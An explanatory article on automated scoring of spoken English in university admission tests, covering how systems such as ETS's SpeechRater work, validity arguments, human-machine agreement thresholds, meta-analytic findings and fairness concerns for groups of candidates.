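# Automated speaking assessment for academic English: how it scores, how well it is validated, and whom it may misjudge

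## How software scores a spoken answer, and what makes the score valid

In automated speaking assessment, a computer scores recorded speech, with or without human markers. Several English tests that universities accept from applicants now use it for some or all of the speaking score. The best known are TOEFL iBT, from the American non-profit ETS (Educational Testing Service); PTE Academic, from the education company Pearson; and the Duolingo English Test, from the maker of the language app. Cambridge University Press & Assessment has its own automated markers, and similar software grades practice recordings in university English courses.

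Most test takers grew up speaking another language and are applying to study in English. Universities usually set a minimum score for admission, often with a separate minimum for speaking. Some governments require a test score before they issue a student visa. Universities also use scores to decide which admitted students take English support courses. An applicant who falls just short of a minimum may have to pay to retake the test or wait a year.

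Such a test should sample the kind of speech used at university. *Exploring the speaking construct in academic settings in a digital age* (Nakatsuhara, May and Khabbazbashi, 2023) examines more than 40 hours of recorded speech from 17 online classes at an Australian university and 23 online PhD supervision meetings at a British one. It identifies 45 language functions (things people do with speech, such as asking for clarification) and checks which of them also occur in the video-call version of the IELTS speaking test, where a human examiner interviews the candidate. Most of the core functions for conveying information were common in both the teaching sessions and the test. Apart from asking for clarification, the interactional functions tended to be more common in the teaching sessions, partly because one part of the test is a monologue. The study, which the owners of IELTS paid for, found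 this gap in a test with a live examiner, whereas a candidate who talks to a microphone has nobody to interrupt, question or agree with.

Interaction matters more as teaching moves towards discussion. Shahizan and Brunfaut (2023), in *Validating a group oral task in a university entry test*, point out that group assessments now count towards degrees at many universities. Palmour (2023), in *Assessing speaking through multimodal oral presentations*, uses a framework of speaking skills that includes clear pronunciation, suitable register, summarising, giving reasons, managing turns, judging what an audience already understands and using slides well. Academic speaking therefore combines explaining ideas, summarising what others have said or written, arguing for a view, and taking turns with people who may disagree.

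### From recording to score

Suppose a candidate has 45 seconds to summarise a short talk about student housing. The computer records the answer as a sequence of 720,000 numbers, at a common rate of 16,000 a second. These numbers represent both the candidate's voice and background noise such as the laptop fan.

Speech recognition software then turns the recording into a written transcript. Say a candidate says, "The speaker argues that cheap housing attracts new students to the city," and the software returns, "The speaker argues that sheep housing attracts students to the old city." The transcript has one wrong word ("sheep"), one missing word ("new") and one added word ("old"). The *word error rate* is the total number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the candidate spoke, which here is 3 out of 12, or 25%.

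That percentage does not show how the errors affect the score. The faulty transcript also has 12 words, so the measurement of words per minute is still correct, but measurements of vocabulary and relevance are wrong because the candidate now appears to be talking about sheep. Recognisers can also err in a learner's favour by transcribing "he go" as "he goes", which removes a mistake that a human marker would have heard.

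Before scoring, the system has to detect recordings that software should not score, such as silence, speech in the wrong language, or the question read back word for word. An ETS report, *Automated Scoring of Speaking Tasks in the Test of English-for-Teaching (TEFT)* (2015), describes filtering models for this purpose in a simulation of hybrid scoring, where humans and software both contribute to the scores. If a filter misses such a recording, an answer that deserves zero may receive a respectable mark.

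For the answers that pass, the software computes measurements from the transcript and the audio. Then a scoring model combines them. In the ETS system this was multiple linear regression, which is a weighted sum. An invented example, on a scale from 0 to 4:

score = 0.4 + 0.012 × (words per minute) − 0.06 × (long pauses) + 1.5 × (pronunciation measure)

A candidate who says 96 words in 45 seconds is speaking at 128 words per minute. With six long pauses and a pronunciation measure of 0.8, the sum comes to just under 2.8. Real systems use more measurements, and better-chosen ones, but do the same kind of arithmetic. A single answer is weak evidence, so the last step is to combine several. *A three-stage approach to the automated scoring of spontaneous spoken responses* describes ETS's SpeechRater as of 2011, when it processed six speaking tasks from a practice version of TOEFL. The provider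 converts the combined result to the scale that candidates and universities see.

The weights in the sum come from training. Developers collect recordings that human markers have already scored, let the model predict each mark, and adjust the weights to shrink the gap. A standard measure of the gap is the mean squared error:

$$\text{mean squared error}=\frac{(h_1-m_1)^2+(h_2-m_2)^2+\dots+(h_n-m_n)^2}{n}$$

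Here $h_1$ is the human mark for the first answer, $m_1$ is the model's prediction for it, and so on for all $n$ answers. If the humans gave 3, 4 and 2 and the model predicts 2.8, 3.5 and 2.6, the squared gaps are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.36, and their mean is about 0.22. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so when a recording contains little useful information, a model trained this way tends to predict a mark closer to the middle of the scale.

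Developers then test the model on recordings not used in training. The Speak & Improve corpus, a Cambridge collection of learners' speech, has 6,642 submissions for training, 438 for tuning and 300 for the final test.

The model learns to reproduce human marks and has no other measure of speaking ability. If the markers were harsh on one kind of voice, the model learns to be harsh on it too. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of evidence from the machine's scores back to the human ratings. The researchers work at ETS, which sells such scoring, and they want the human ratings justified first, through trained and qualified markers, annotated sample answers, and continuous checks that the markers apply the scale as its designers intended.

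### Three kinds of scorer

A *feature-based scorer* computes named measurements and combines them with a fairly simple model, as in the invented sum above. SpeechRater and the marker for Cambridge's Linguaskill speaking test are examples, according to *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026), a Cambridge study with funding from the university's own test provider. People can inspect this kind of scorer. An expert can look at the list of measurements, ask what each has to do with speaking ability, and object if pauses weigh too much. But the scorer misses whatever the list leaves out. Gao and colleagues say that the coherence of a long answer, or whether the speaker achieved what the task asked for, is very difficult to capture this way.

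An *end-to-end scorer* maps its input straight to a score without using the list. Developers start with a large neural network that has already learned general patterns from speech or text, then train it further on human marks. One version takes the raw audio. Another takes the transcript, so it still depends on speech recognition. The network may learn qualities that developers didn't think to measure, but nobody can see directly what it has learned. It may have learned a *shortcut*, a surface property that a scorer relies on more than human markers do. Answer length is the obvious candidate, and the network can detect it from the input without being given a word count. In both of the end-to-end scorers that Gao and colleagues built, the scores followed length more closely than the examiners' marks did.

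With a *large language model*, developers can also skip training on human marks. They give a general-purpose model the transcript (or, with some models, the audio), the marking criteria and an instruction to score. They may add a few marked examples to the instruction, or fine-tune the model on many. Casabianca and colleagues stress that, without fine-tuning, nothing explicitly ties the output to human ratings. They also warn that small changes in the instruction's wording can change the scores a lot, and they ask for evidence that scores stay consistent over time. Their trials used GPT-4, which is several generations old, but a stronger model would still lack an explicit tie to human marks without fine-tuning, even though its scores may agree with them. On the Speak & Improve test set, Qwen2.5-72B, an open Chinese model, ranked answers almost as accurately without fine-tuning as Gao and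 colleagues' fine-tuned text scorer. Its rank correlation with the examiners' marks was 0.755, against 0.758 for the fine-tuned scorer, where 1 would mean an identical order.

### What the score ought to measure

Testers call the ability a test is meant to measure the *construct*. In a test of academic English speaking, the construct is the ability to speak English well enough for university study. A student shows this ability when they summarise a lecture for a classmate and answer the classmate's questions.

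*Construct under-representation* occurs when a score covers too little of the ability the test is meant to measure. If every task asks candidates to read sentences aloud, someone who cannot follow or join a seminar discussion may still get full marks. Scoring can also cause this problem, as when a task calls for an argument but the scorer measures only pace and pronunciation.

The opposite fault is *construct-irrelevant variance*, differences in scores that come from something other than the ability being tested. For example, two candidates may speak equally well, but one gets a lower score because a cheap microphone makes the recogniser miss a tenth of that candidate's words.

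Cambridge's own paper on its test, *Linguaskill building a validity argument for the speaking test*, lists scepticism about construct coverage, together with candidates' cheating, among problems not typically associated with human marking. But human marking can also have problems with coverage. Palmour studied presentations that help decide admission to British degree programmes and found that teachers' marking and their criteria sometimes focused too narrowly on language, even though the same teachers valued students' use of slides and gesture. The study was small, with 14 questionnaire respondents and fieldwork at two universities, but it shows that the problem can occur without scoring software. A model trained on marks like those would learn the same narrow focus.

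The term "pronunciation" is used for three different things. *Intelligibility* is how much of a speaker's words listeners understand. Researchers usually measure it by having listeners write down what they hear and counting the words that match. *Comprehensibility* is how easy listeners find the speaker to understand, which they rate, for instance, on a nine-point scale from extremely easy to impossible. *Accentedness* is how different the speaker sounds from the variety of English that listeners speak or expect, and listeners rate this too.

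Intelligibility, comprehensibility and accentedness are only partly related. *The relationships among L2 fluency, intelligibility, comprehensibility, and accentedness* (Chau and Huensch, 2025) pooled 49 reports from 1995 to 2023 and found an average correlation of .75 between comprehensibility and accentedness. Intelligibility and comprehensibility correlated at .57, and in the early experiments some listeners found speech hard to understand even though they had written it down correctly. Intelligibility and accentedness correlated at only .32, so they share about a tenth of their variation, and many speakers with strong accents are fully intelligible.

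This suggests that intelligibility and comprehensibility belong to the construct of an admission test, but that accentedness by itself does not. Separating them is difficult. Chau and Huensch found that intelligibility and accentedness were more strongly linked in controlled tasks, where speakers read a set text aloud, and reading aloud is a convenient task for software. Word error rate resembles the dictation measure of intelligibility, except that a recogniser transcribes the speech instead of a human listener. A transcript full of errors is evidence about that recogniser's accuracy, and people may have understood every word. Developers have to test whether recognisers are equally accurate for speakers of all first languages.

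### The validity argument

To judge whether a score is valid, researchers usually set out the chain of claims that leads from a candidate's performance to the decision based on the score, and look for evidence for each claim, because no single number can settle the question. This is called a *validity argument*. Chapelle and Voss, in *Validity Argument in Language Testing*, name Michael Kane as the principal architect of the approach. Chapelle, Enright and Jamieson applied it to TOEFL iBT in 2008 and identified six links in the chain. *Assessing Speaking Proficiency* (Fan and Yan, 2020) explains these links using the TOEFL speaking test as an example.

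The chain starts with the tasks, which have to call for the kinds of speech that university study requires. Test makers can identify these by interviewing specialists in academic English. Casabianca and colleagues recommend designing tasks with automated scoring in mind, which is sensible but also encourages test makers to favour tasks that software handles well. Gao and colleagues, for example, worked only with monologues and left dialogue for later.

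Next, the marks for those tasks have to be accurate, a link Fan and Yan call evaluation. With human markers, researchers ask whether the rating scale works, whether markers apply it consistently, and whether a marker's own first language affects how they treat certain candidates. Automation changes this link most. Researchers then ask how well the transcript matches the speech, whether the filters catch unscorable answers, how closely machine scores match human ones, and whether they match equally well for every group of candidates. Providers publish more about human-machine agreement than about anything else, and the field has numerical thresholds for it. But agreement only measures how well the machine matches the markers, so it is weak evidence of accuracy when the markers themselves were inconsistent.

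*Generalisation* is the claim that the candidate would have got about the same score with other tasks, another version of the test, another day or another marker. The statistic for it is *reliability*, which runs from 0 to 1. In the classical theory it is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between candidates:

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of observed scores}}$$

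If a fifth of the variation in scores comes from luck with the topic, the marker or the day, reliability is 0.8. Adding tasks raises it. When one task has a reliability of $r$, the combined reliability of $k$ comparable tasks is $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$, so six tasks with a reliability of 0.5 each have a combined reliability of about 0.86.

A fixed scoring model removes some of the luck from scoring because it gives the same recording the same score every time, which no human marker can guarantee. A large language model may not, because its output can vary from run to run and the company behind it may change the model. Even perfectly repeatable scoring doesn't correct for a candidate's luck in getting a topic they know well. Nor does it make the scores valid, since a model that scored answers by word count alone would also be consistent.

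That absurd scorer would fail at *explanation*, the claim that the scores reflect academic speaking ability and not something that merely accompanies it. For human marking, researchers compare the language of stronger and weaker candidates, and ask markers to think aloud as they score. Scoring models can't be studied by thinking aloud. A large language model can write out reasons on request, and Casabianca and colleagues propose that experts compare those reasons with the construct, but a plausible reason doesn't prove how the model reached the score. When a model uses named measurements, experts can inspect the weight given to each. With neural networks, they have to read scored answers at every level or use tools that highlight which words influenced the result, and Casabianca and colleagues concede that such explanations are not always useful. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated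 L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) warns that a high correlation with human scores does not make an opaque system trustworthy.

The next claim is *extrapolation*, that test scores reflect performance outside the test, in seminars and supervisions. *Investigating the Real-World Relevance of an Academic English Speaking Test* (2026) treats evidence for this claim as critical when universities use a test. A researcher might correlate speaking scores with lecturers' judgements of the same students, or check whether trained markers listen for the same things as subject teachers. The second check has no direct equivalent for software because software, unlike a human marker, is not a listener like the people in a seminar. Its standard comes from people who listened to other candidates.

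Researchers have also studied this link less than they could have. Fan and Yan sorted 104 studies of speaking tests from two leading journals, and most fell under evaluation, generalisation or explanation.

The last link is the decision itself, or *utilisation*. Admissions staff have to understand what a score means, the minimum score has to be defensible, and the test should benefit how people teach and learn English. Replacing human markers with software can undermine the minimum without anyone noticing. If a university set its minimum when humans did the marking, and the software scores the same performances slightly lower, some applicants near the minimum will lose their places with no change in their English. Casabianca and colleagues therefore want section and total scores compared under both kinds of marking, along with the consequences, including those in classrooms. If candidates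 come to believe that the software rewards steady, unbroken talk, preparation courses will drill it, and students will start university having practised the wrong way of speaking for seminars.

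## The agreement thresholds for automated scores and what studies find against them

Before software marks speech in a high-stakes test, the provider has to show that the software's scores are close enough to those of trained human markers. The field's usual thresholds for this agreement come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), by Williamson, Xi and Breyer of ETS. Its guidelines are for high-stakes tests in which machine scores complement human ones. Besides agreement, the provider should show that the software suits the test's purpose, that its scores relate to independent measures of the ability, and that they stay consistent across tasks and versions of the test. The provider should also study how using the scores affects candidates as a whole and particular groups.

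Two later ETS documents restate the numerical conditions: *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) and *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a 2023 memorandum by Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues.

| What the provider compares | Condition |
|---|---|
| One human marker with another | Agreement of at least .70 |
| The machine with a human marker | Agreement of at least .70 |
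| Machine-human agreement with human-human agreement | A drop of less than .10 |
| Average machine score with average human mark, all candidates | Less than .15 of a standard deviation apart |
| The same two averages within each group of candidates | Less than .10 or .15 of a standard deviation apart |

The .70 threshold is a convention, chosen partly because a correlation of .70 means that machine and human scores share about half their variation (.70 squared is .49), and partly because testers commonly use .70 as the minimum reliability for human markers. Neither reason is based on how many applicants an automated scorer would put on the wrong side of a university's minimum score. At a correlation of .70, predictions of human marks from machine scores would still typically miss by about 0.71 of a standard deviation, compared with a full standard deviation for guessing the average every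 time. ETS defends the value mainly on experience, says that it is "not immutable", and treats thresholds as checkpoints in a larger decision.

### Correlation, kappa and mean difference

The *Pearson correlation* shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1. With $h_i$ for the human mark on answer $i$, $m_i$ for the machine score, and $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ for their averages:

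$$r=\frac{\sum (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum (h_i-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

Correlation ignores the general level of the scores. If the machine took a full mark off every candidate, $r$ would not change at all.

*Quadratic weighted kappa* does respond to the level. It compares the squared gaps between human and machine with the squared gaps that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

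Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of answers to which the human gave mark $i$ and the machine gave mark $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share to expect if someone shuffled the machine's scores and dealt them out at random. A miss of two marks counts four times as much as a miss of one. The top of the fraction is the mean squared error from the previous section, and the bottom works out as a sum of variances and the squared difference in averages, which gives a simpler form that also handles half marks:

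$$\kappa=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{s_h^2+s_m^2+(\bar h-\bar m)^2}$$

where $s_h$ and $s_m$ are the standard deviations of the human and machine scores. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. ETS warns that kappa tends to come out lower on scales with few points, so .70 on a scale from 0 to 2 is a tougher demand than .70 on a longer one.

The *standardised mean difference* is the gap between the averages, in units of the human marks' standard deviation:

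$$d=\frac{\bar m-\bar h}{s_h}$$

Some researchers divide by a pooled standard deviation of both sets of scores instead. For a group of candidates, the numerator uses that group's averages, but $s_h$ still comes from the whole sample. A negative value means that the machine gives lower scores on average than the markers do.

### A scorer that passes overall and fails one group

In this invented example, 12 candidates take a speaking task marked from 0 to 4. Nine grew up speaking language A and three language B. The machine scores are listed in the same order as the human marks.

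| First language | Human marks | Machine scores | Human average | Machine average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5, 3, 3, 2.5, 4, 4 | 2.67 | 2.72 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | | | 2.75 | 2.67 |

The correlation over all 12 is .93, the mean squared error is 0.125 and kappa is .92. Even if two humans agreed perfectly, with a kappa of 1, the scorer's kappa would be less than .10 lower. The human marks have a standard deviation of 0.92, so the overall standardised mean difference is −0.08 ÷ 0.92, or −0.09. The scorer meets every overall condition on machine scores.

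For speakers of language B the difference is −0.50 ÷ 0.92, or −0.54, more than three times the looser limit. The machine scores each of them half a mark too low. Some speakers of language A also get scores that are half a mark out, but those errors go in both directions and nearly cancel. Correlation within group B would not reveal the problem either, because the machine puts the three candidates in the right order and their correlation is 1.

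Three real candidates would be too few to prove anything. ETS notes that group samples are often small and recommends confidence intervals. Suppose the gap between machine and human scores varies across candidates with a standard deviation half that of the human scores. A sample of 25 would then have a margin of error of about ±0.20, twice the stricter limit, and the provider would need about 400 candidates from that group to reduce it to ±0.05. For a less common first language, a "pass" may only mean that there were too few candidates to detect a difference.

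A gap in averages can arise even if the model treats every first language identically. Scoring models tend to pull their predictions towards the middle of the scale, so a group with unusually strong speakers will look under-scored. For this reason, ETS also describes tests that compare candidates from different groups who deserve the same mark, but it is hard to know what mark a candidate deserves.

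### The ceiling set by human marks

Markers get tired, some are harsher than others, and a pleasant delivery can make them generous about grammar. A second marker may well give the same answer a different mark. Statisticians separate a mark into a *true score*, which is the average the answer would get from all the markers who might have marked it, and an error that depends on who marked it. If those errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, the correlation between two markers' scores equals the reliability of one marker's scores.

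Now imagine a perfect machine that outputs the true score every time. It still won't match a single human marker perfectly, because that marker's errors remain. Its correlation with the marker is

$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\text{reliability of the human marks}}$$

If reliability is .70, the ceiling is √.70, or about .84. If it is .50, the ceiling is about .71, so even a perfect machine would barely meet the .70 threshold. Low reliability also harms training. ETS reports that when kappa between its human markers falls below .60, models trained on their scores are nearly always too inaccurate to use.

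Under this formula, when reliability is .70, two human markers correlate at .70 with each other, but a perfect machine would correlate at .84 with either of them. A machine can agree with human markers better than they agree with each other simply because only one of the two scores being compared contains a marker's random error. Comparing the machine with the true score is fairer. Researchers estimate that correlation by dividing the machine-human correlation by the ceiling, here .84. A machine that correlates at .70 with these markers therefore has an estimated correlation of .70 ÷ .84, or about .84, with the true score.

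ETS has moved towards a statistic that makes this comparison directly, the *proportional reduction in mean squared error*:

$$1-\frac{\text{mean squared error in predicting true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the machine does no better than giving everyone the average. To estimate the statistic, a provider needs a sample of answers with two or more human marks. The results can contradict the older measures. Casabianca and colleagues' 2023 memorandum mentions a test item that had an excellent kappa (.86) and standardised mean difference (.01) but a value of only .25 on the new statistic.

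In ETS's guide, an agreement value below .70 gives "very limited evidence" that the machine measures what the markers were asked to judge. Above .95, machine and human scores are interchangeable for most purposes. Between those values, the right threshold depends on the stakes, how directly the machine score replaces a human one, and what other evidence supports the score. A score from an opaque neural network has less such evidence than one based on a few named measurements, so it needs higher agreement with human scores.

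A scorer that just meets the 2012 conditions falls near the bottom of this range. When machine and human scores are on matching scales, a machine-human correlation of .70 and a human reliability of .70 give .70² ÷ .70 = .70 on the new statistic. ETS names school admission as an example of high stakes, and recommends about .95 where machine scores directly replace human marks. If human reliability is .70, reaching .95 requires a correlation of roughly .82 with a single marker. A university told that its admission test "meets the .70 standard" should ask which statistic the .70 refers to and whether a human also marks the answers.

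### The record across 67 studies

*The human–machine correlation in automated speech evaluation* (Wang and Min, 2026, *Language Testing*) pooled 392 correlations from 67 studies of English learners, dating from 2007 to 2024. The average correlation between machine and human scores was .654 (95% confidence interval .609 to .695), so even the upper end of the interval is just below .70. Wang and Min conclude that automated speech scoring needs substantial improvement before high-stakes tests can use it, and that human markers are still needed.

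The average doesn't fully support that conclusion. It combines results for complete scoring systems with results for single measurements, such as speech rate, whose correlations with human marks averaged .433. It also combines scores for single answers (.555) with scores for a speaker's whole performance (.718). The second figure is closer to what an admission test reports, because a candidate's result comes from several answers. Some of the shortfall also comes from the human marks. If the markers in a typical study had a reliability of .70, a correlation of .654 with their marks would mean a correlation of about .78 with the true scores. Wang and Min take the .70 benchmark from *Evaluations of Automated Scoring Systems in Practice* (Rotou and Rupp, 2020), which itself calls for evaluations to take account of the purpose of the scoring, the design of the test and the quality of the human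 marks.

The average may also overstate the software's performance. Wang and Min found signs of publication bias across the whole set of studies and applied a statistical correction. The average correlation was .689 in conference papers and .353 in dissertations. They suggest that new technical methods tend to appear at conferences first, but the same pattern would arise if researchers left disappointing results unpublished. Correlation also doesn't measure whether scores are too high or too low overall, so a system that scored everyone too harshly could still have a high correlation.

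The results differ a good deal by what the scores were meant to cover:

| What the machine scored | Average correlation with human marks |
|---|---|
| Delivery (fluency and pronunciation together) | .784 |
| Overall speaking proficiency | .686 |
| Fluency | .618 |
| Pronunciation | .606 |
| Content | .574 |
| Grammar and vocabulary | .499 |

Only delivery exceeds .70. For academic speaking, the low figure for content matters most, because the value of a seminar contribution depends on its relevance and reasoning. The correlation for content was higher when candidates spoke about something they had read or heard (.627) than when they spoke only from their own ideas (.441). Software can compare a summary with its source, but it has little to compare with an opinion on an open topic. This favours tasks such as lecture summaries, which a test of academic English needs anyway.

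Correlations rose steeply with the human markers' reliability, as the ceiling formula predicts, and averaged .663 with trained markers and .523 with untrained ones. They also varied by method, averaging .743 for systems built on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, and .659 for those using regression. Systems that learned their own measurements from the data, wholly or in part, did better than those that relied only on measurements chosen by experts. Providers therefore often have to choose between closer agreement with human marks and a scorer that is easier to inspect.

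Other results are less clear. Word error rate had no significant effect on the correlation, which is surprising because so much scoring starts from a transcript. But the studies also differed in tasks, markers and algorithms, and an average over all speakers can't show whether recognition errors disadvantage speakers of a particular first language. Scores for children agreed better with human marks than scores for adults did (.776 against .629), perhaps because the studies of children used newer algorithms. Wang and Min tested each factor on its own, so they couldn't separate the effects of factors that varied together.

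The averages rise over time, from .597 in studies up to 2010 to .641 for 2011 to 2017 and .680 since 2018. The confidence intervals for the three periods overlap widely, although the trend by year of publication is statistically significant. The analysis includes no studies after 2024, so it does not cover the newest language models. It also covers only monologues and simulated conversations, so it provides no evidence on scoring discussions between people.

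### Whether agreement is enough

Even a score of .95 on ETS's preferred statistic might not show that a new system's scores are valid, as a dispute over essay scoring suggests. In 2012 Shermis and Hamner compared commercial essay-scoring systems, and their study was widely publicized for the claim that software scored students' essays as accurately as human readers. In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, Perelman (2024) objects above all that they never said what ability they meant by "writing". Half of the samples were short one-paragraph answers, not essays. Without a definition of the construct, high agreement shows only that humans and machines give similar scores, not what those scores measure.

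Scores can agree closely even when they measure different abilities. ETS notes that reliable reading and maths scores often correlate highly, yet nobody would use a maths test to measure reading. In speech, people who talk quickly and smoothly tend to have larger vocabularies and better grammar. An automated scorer that relied on pace and answer length could therefore agree well with human markers who were judging the argument, but it would disagree with them about a candidate who spoke slowly and argued very well.

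Research on large language models also hints that machines score answers differently from people. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, analysed 890 results from studies in which such models scored children's short written answers. The difficulty of a task for expert human markers had no detectable effect on how well the models scored it, and some of the tasks that humans found easiest to mark were the hardest for the models. The finding may not apply to speech, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that agrees with human markers on one task will agree with them on another, even one that looks easier.

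The most serious objection is that a machine can repeat the same error throughout a candidate's test. If the recogniser misidentifies a certain vowel, it does so in every answer, and neither a longer test nor a retake will average the error away. Human markers have quirks too, but when a provider assigns answers to them at random, a candidate who gets a harsh marker on the first task will probably get a kinder one on the second. ETS distinguishes these two kinds of error in its own guide and accepts that systematic differences could make decisions based on machine scores invalid even when the human marks are sound. An average gap of a tenth of a mark is therefore a worse problem if it falls entirely on one group than if it comes from ordinary disagreement.

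The usual checks also miss any unfairness that the machine has learned from the human marks. If every marker takes half a mark off for a particular accent, the markers still agree with each other, and the "true score", which is only the average of their marks, contains the same deduction. A machine that copies the deduction therefore passes the subgroup check. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* argues that agreement statistics cannot establish how much inaccuracy human marks contain, or of what type.

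Most researchers in essay scoring still treat agreement with humans as the benchmark, as Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena note in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* (2023). The case for doing so is, if anything, stronger for speaking. People speak to be understood by others, so a trained listener's judgement is direct evidence of whether they can be understood. A marker can also notice that a fluent answer makes no sense. The alternatives have their own problems. Lecturers' opinions of their students, for example, come months after the test, exist only for applicants who were admitted, and mix speaking with knowledge of the subject. They are useful for checking a test, but nobody could train a scorer on them alone.

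Human marks also deserve more trust when evidence supports them. ETS wants providers to have a sound rating scale that markers follow, as well as evidence that markers score unusual answers accurately, that marks on one task predict marks on others, and that all of this holds for every important group of candidates. ETS also claims in its guide that good training can remove markers' biases, which is optimistic, though it asks for monitoring in case they return. With that evidence, human marks are a reasonable target for training and the best single check on automated scores. But comparing scores with them can't reveal a bias that the markers share. A provider needs evidence from outside the scoring to detect one, such as a dictation test of intelligibility with listeners from several countries.

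Professional guidance remains scattered. The American test provider ACT (2021) wrote that no single set of best-practice standards for automated scoring existed. The 2025 paper on generative AI by Casabianca and colleagues is a proposal, not a professional standard. They ask for consistency over time, which a correlation calculated once, before launch, cannot show. In one example of an outside check, New Zealand's educational research council, NZCER (2026), reviewed an automated writing marker for the country's qualifications authority. The reviewers compared machine and human marks task by task, examined outliers and the spread of scores, and tested for bias by subgroup. They recommended, among other things, monitoring for bias.

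## TOEFL iBT: from shared human and machine scoring to mostly machine scoring

ETS has twice changed how it scores the speaking section of TOEFL iBT since 2019. Only humans marked the answers until August 2019, when ETS added its scoring engine, SpeechRater, as a second marker on every answer. Since 21 January 2026, software has scored most answers without a human, and new tasks have replaced the old ones. The new tasks and scoring are linked, since automated scoring with results within 72 hours was one of ETS's requirements for the design, according to *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025).

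### How SpeechRater scores and filters answers

ETS first used SpeechRater, a feature-based scorer, on practice tests in 2006. It measures fluency, pronunciation, prosody (the rhythm, stress and melody of speech), vocabulary and grammar. Over the next ten years, ETS added measures of content and coherence, according to *Automated Scoring of Nonnative Speech Using the SpeechRater v. 5.0 Engine* (Chen, Zechner and colleagues, 2018).

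The recogniser supplies a transcript and a time for each word, and these times are used to calculate fluency measurements such as words per minute and the number of pauses. Other programs analyse pitch and loudness to measure prosody, and sentence structure to measure grammar. Content is harder to measure because comparing the words of an answer with those of the question, or of other answers to it, shows only whether the candidate used the expected words, not whether the reasoning is sound.

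Loukina and Yoon explain that ETS designs each measurement to correspond to some aspect of speaking. ETS has to choose carefully which measurements go into the weighted sum because many of them overlap. For example, people who pause often also say fewer words per minute, so a regression that includes both measurements may give one of them an odd weight, even one that rewards pausing. For version 5.0, deployed in 2016, ETS improved how it selects the measurements.

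Yoon, Cahill and colleagues (2018), in *Atypical Inputs in Educational Applications*, tested SpeechRater's filter for unscorable answers on recordings of 45 to 60 seconds from a practice test. Human markers had judged 605 of 6,000 answers unscorable. Most of these were failed recordings, and in most of the rest the candidate had said nothing. The basic filter caught 80% of the unscorable answers in the test set, and 17% of the answers it flagged were scorable. It classified 96% of answers correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would have been right for 89%.

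The researchers then added a rule to flag answers that the recogniser had probably transcribed badly, because its word error rate on this kind of speech was 37%, which was good for 2018. The extended filter caught 90% of the unscorable answers, but humans could score a third of the answers it flagged. The machine was less accurate on these, with scores that differed from the human ones by an average of 0.83 of a mark on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 0.48 for the scorable answers that were not flagged. The filter left about 4% of the scorable answers without a score, which is tolerable in a practice test, but in a real test a human has to mark them.

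Hardly anyone cheats on a practice test, so this study gives little evidence about cheating. A speech recited from memory is much harder to catch than silence. The recogniser transcribes it well, every measurement looks normal, and the score may come out too high. Yoon and colleagues describe research on detecting such speeches by matching them against test-preparation websites and other candidates' answers. They also say that in ETS's high-stakes tests at the time, a human read each essay before the engine did.

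### One human and one engine, 2019 to 2026

From 1 August 2019, ETS had both a human marker and SpeechRater rate every answer in the real test. With four tasks, each candidate received four human ratings and four machine ratings. ETS advertised the total of eight as an improvement on the previous six, although human ratings had fallen from six to four. ETS said the software assessed pronunciation, fluency, vocabulary and grammar, and the humans assessed content, meaning and language use.

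When the human and machine scores for an answer differed widely, a second human checked it, according to TOEFL Resources' *Some TOEFL Details*, a test-preparation blogger's report of remarks by ETS. If a candidate paid for a score review, ETS did not use SpeechRater. ETS's *Using AI for faster and better scoring* (2024) also describes using a second human when scores disagree. ETS did not disclose how much each score counted, as My Speaking Score's *Humans vs Machines in TOEFL Speaking Scoring* (2022) notes.

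Under this arrangement the human and the engine both scored the whole answer, as far as the engine could. Two ETS researchers, Davis and Papageorgiou, tried another arrangement in *Complementary strengths?* (2021), in which the software scores only what it measures well and humans judge the ideas. They took recorded answers from the TOEFL speaking section and had human markers give separate scores for delivery (such as fluency and pronunciation), language use (vocabulary and grammar) and topic development. SpeechRater scored delivery and language use. The researchers then compared four ways of combining the scores:

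| Delivery | Language use | Topic development |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Human |
| Machine | Human | Human |
| Human | Machine | Human |
| Machine | Machine | Human |

All three mixed combinations were at least as reliable as the single overall mark that a human normally gives. Davis and Papageorgiou think this is probably because a combination contains several observations, which would improve reliability whether humans or machines gave the scores. My Speaking Score, a test-preparation firm, describes the gain as very slight.

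The all-human combination is the fairer comparison, because it also contains three scores. It was the most reliable of the four, and reliability fell steadily as machine scores replaced human ones. Scores that used the engine were somewhat more consistent than one overall human mark, but somewhat less consistent than more detailed human marking, which costs more.

Human markers also found it hard to agree on topic development, according to My Speaking Score's summary, so their marks for it are a poor target for training a model. Every combination in the study used a human to score topic development, so the study provides no evidence for scoring an answer without a human.

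### The tasks since January 2026

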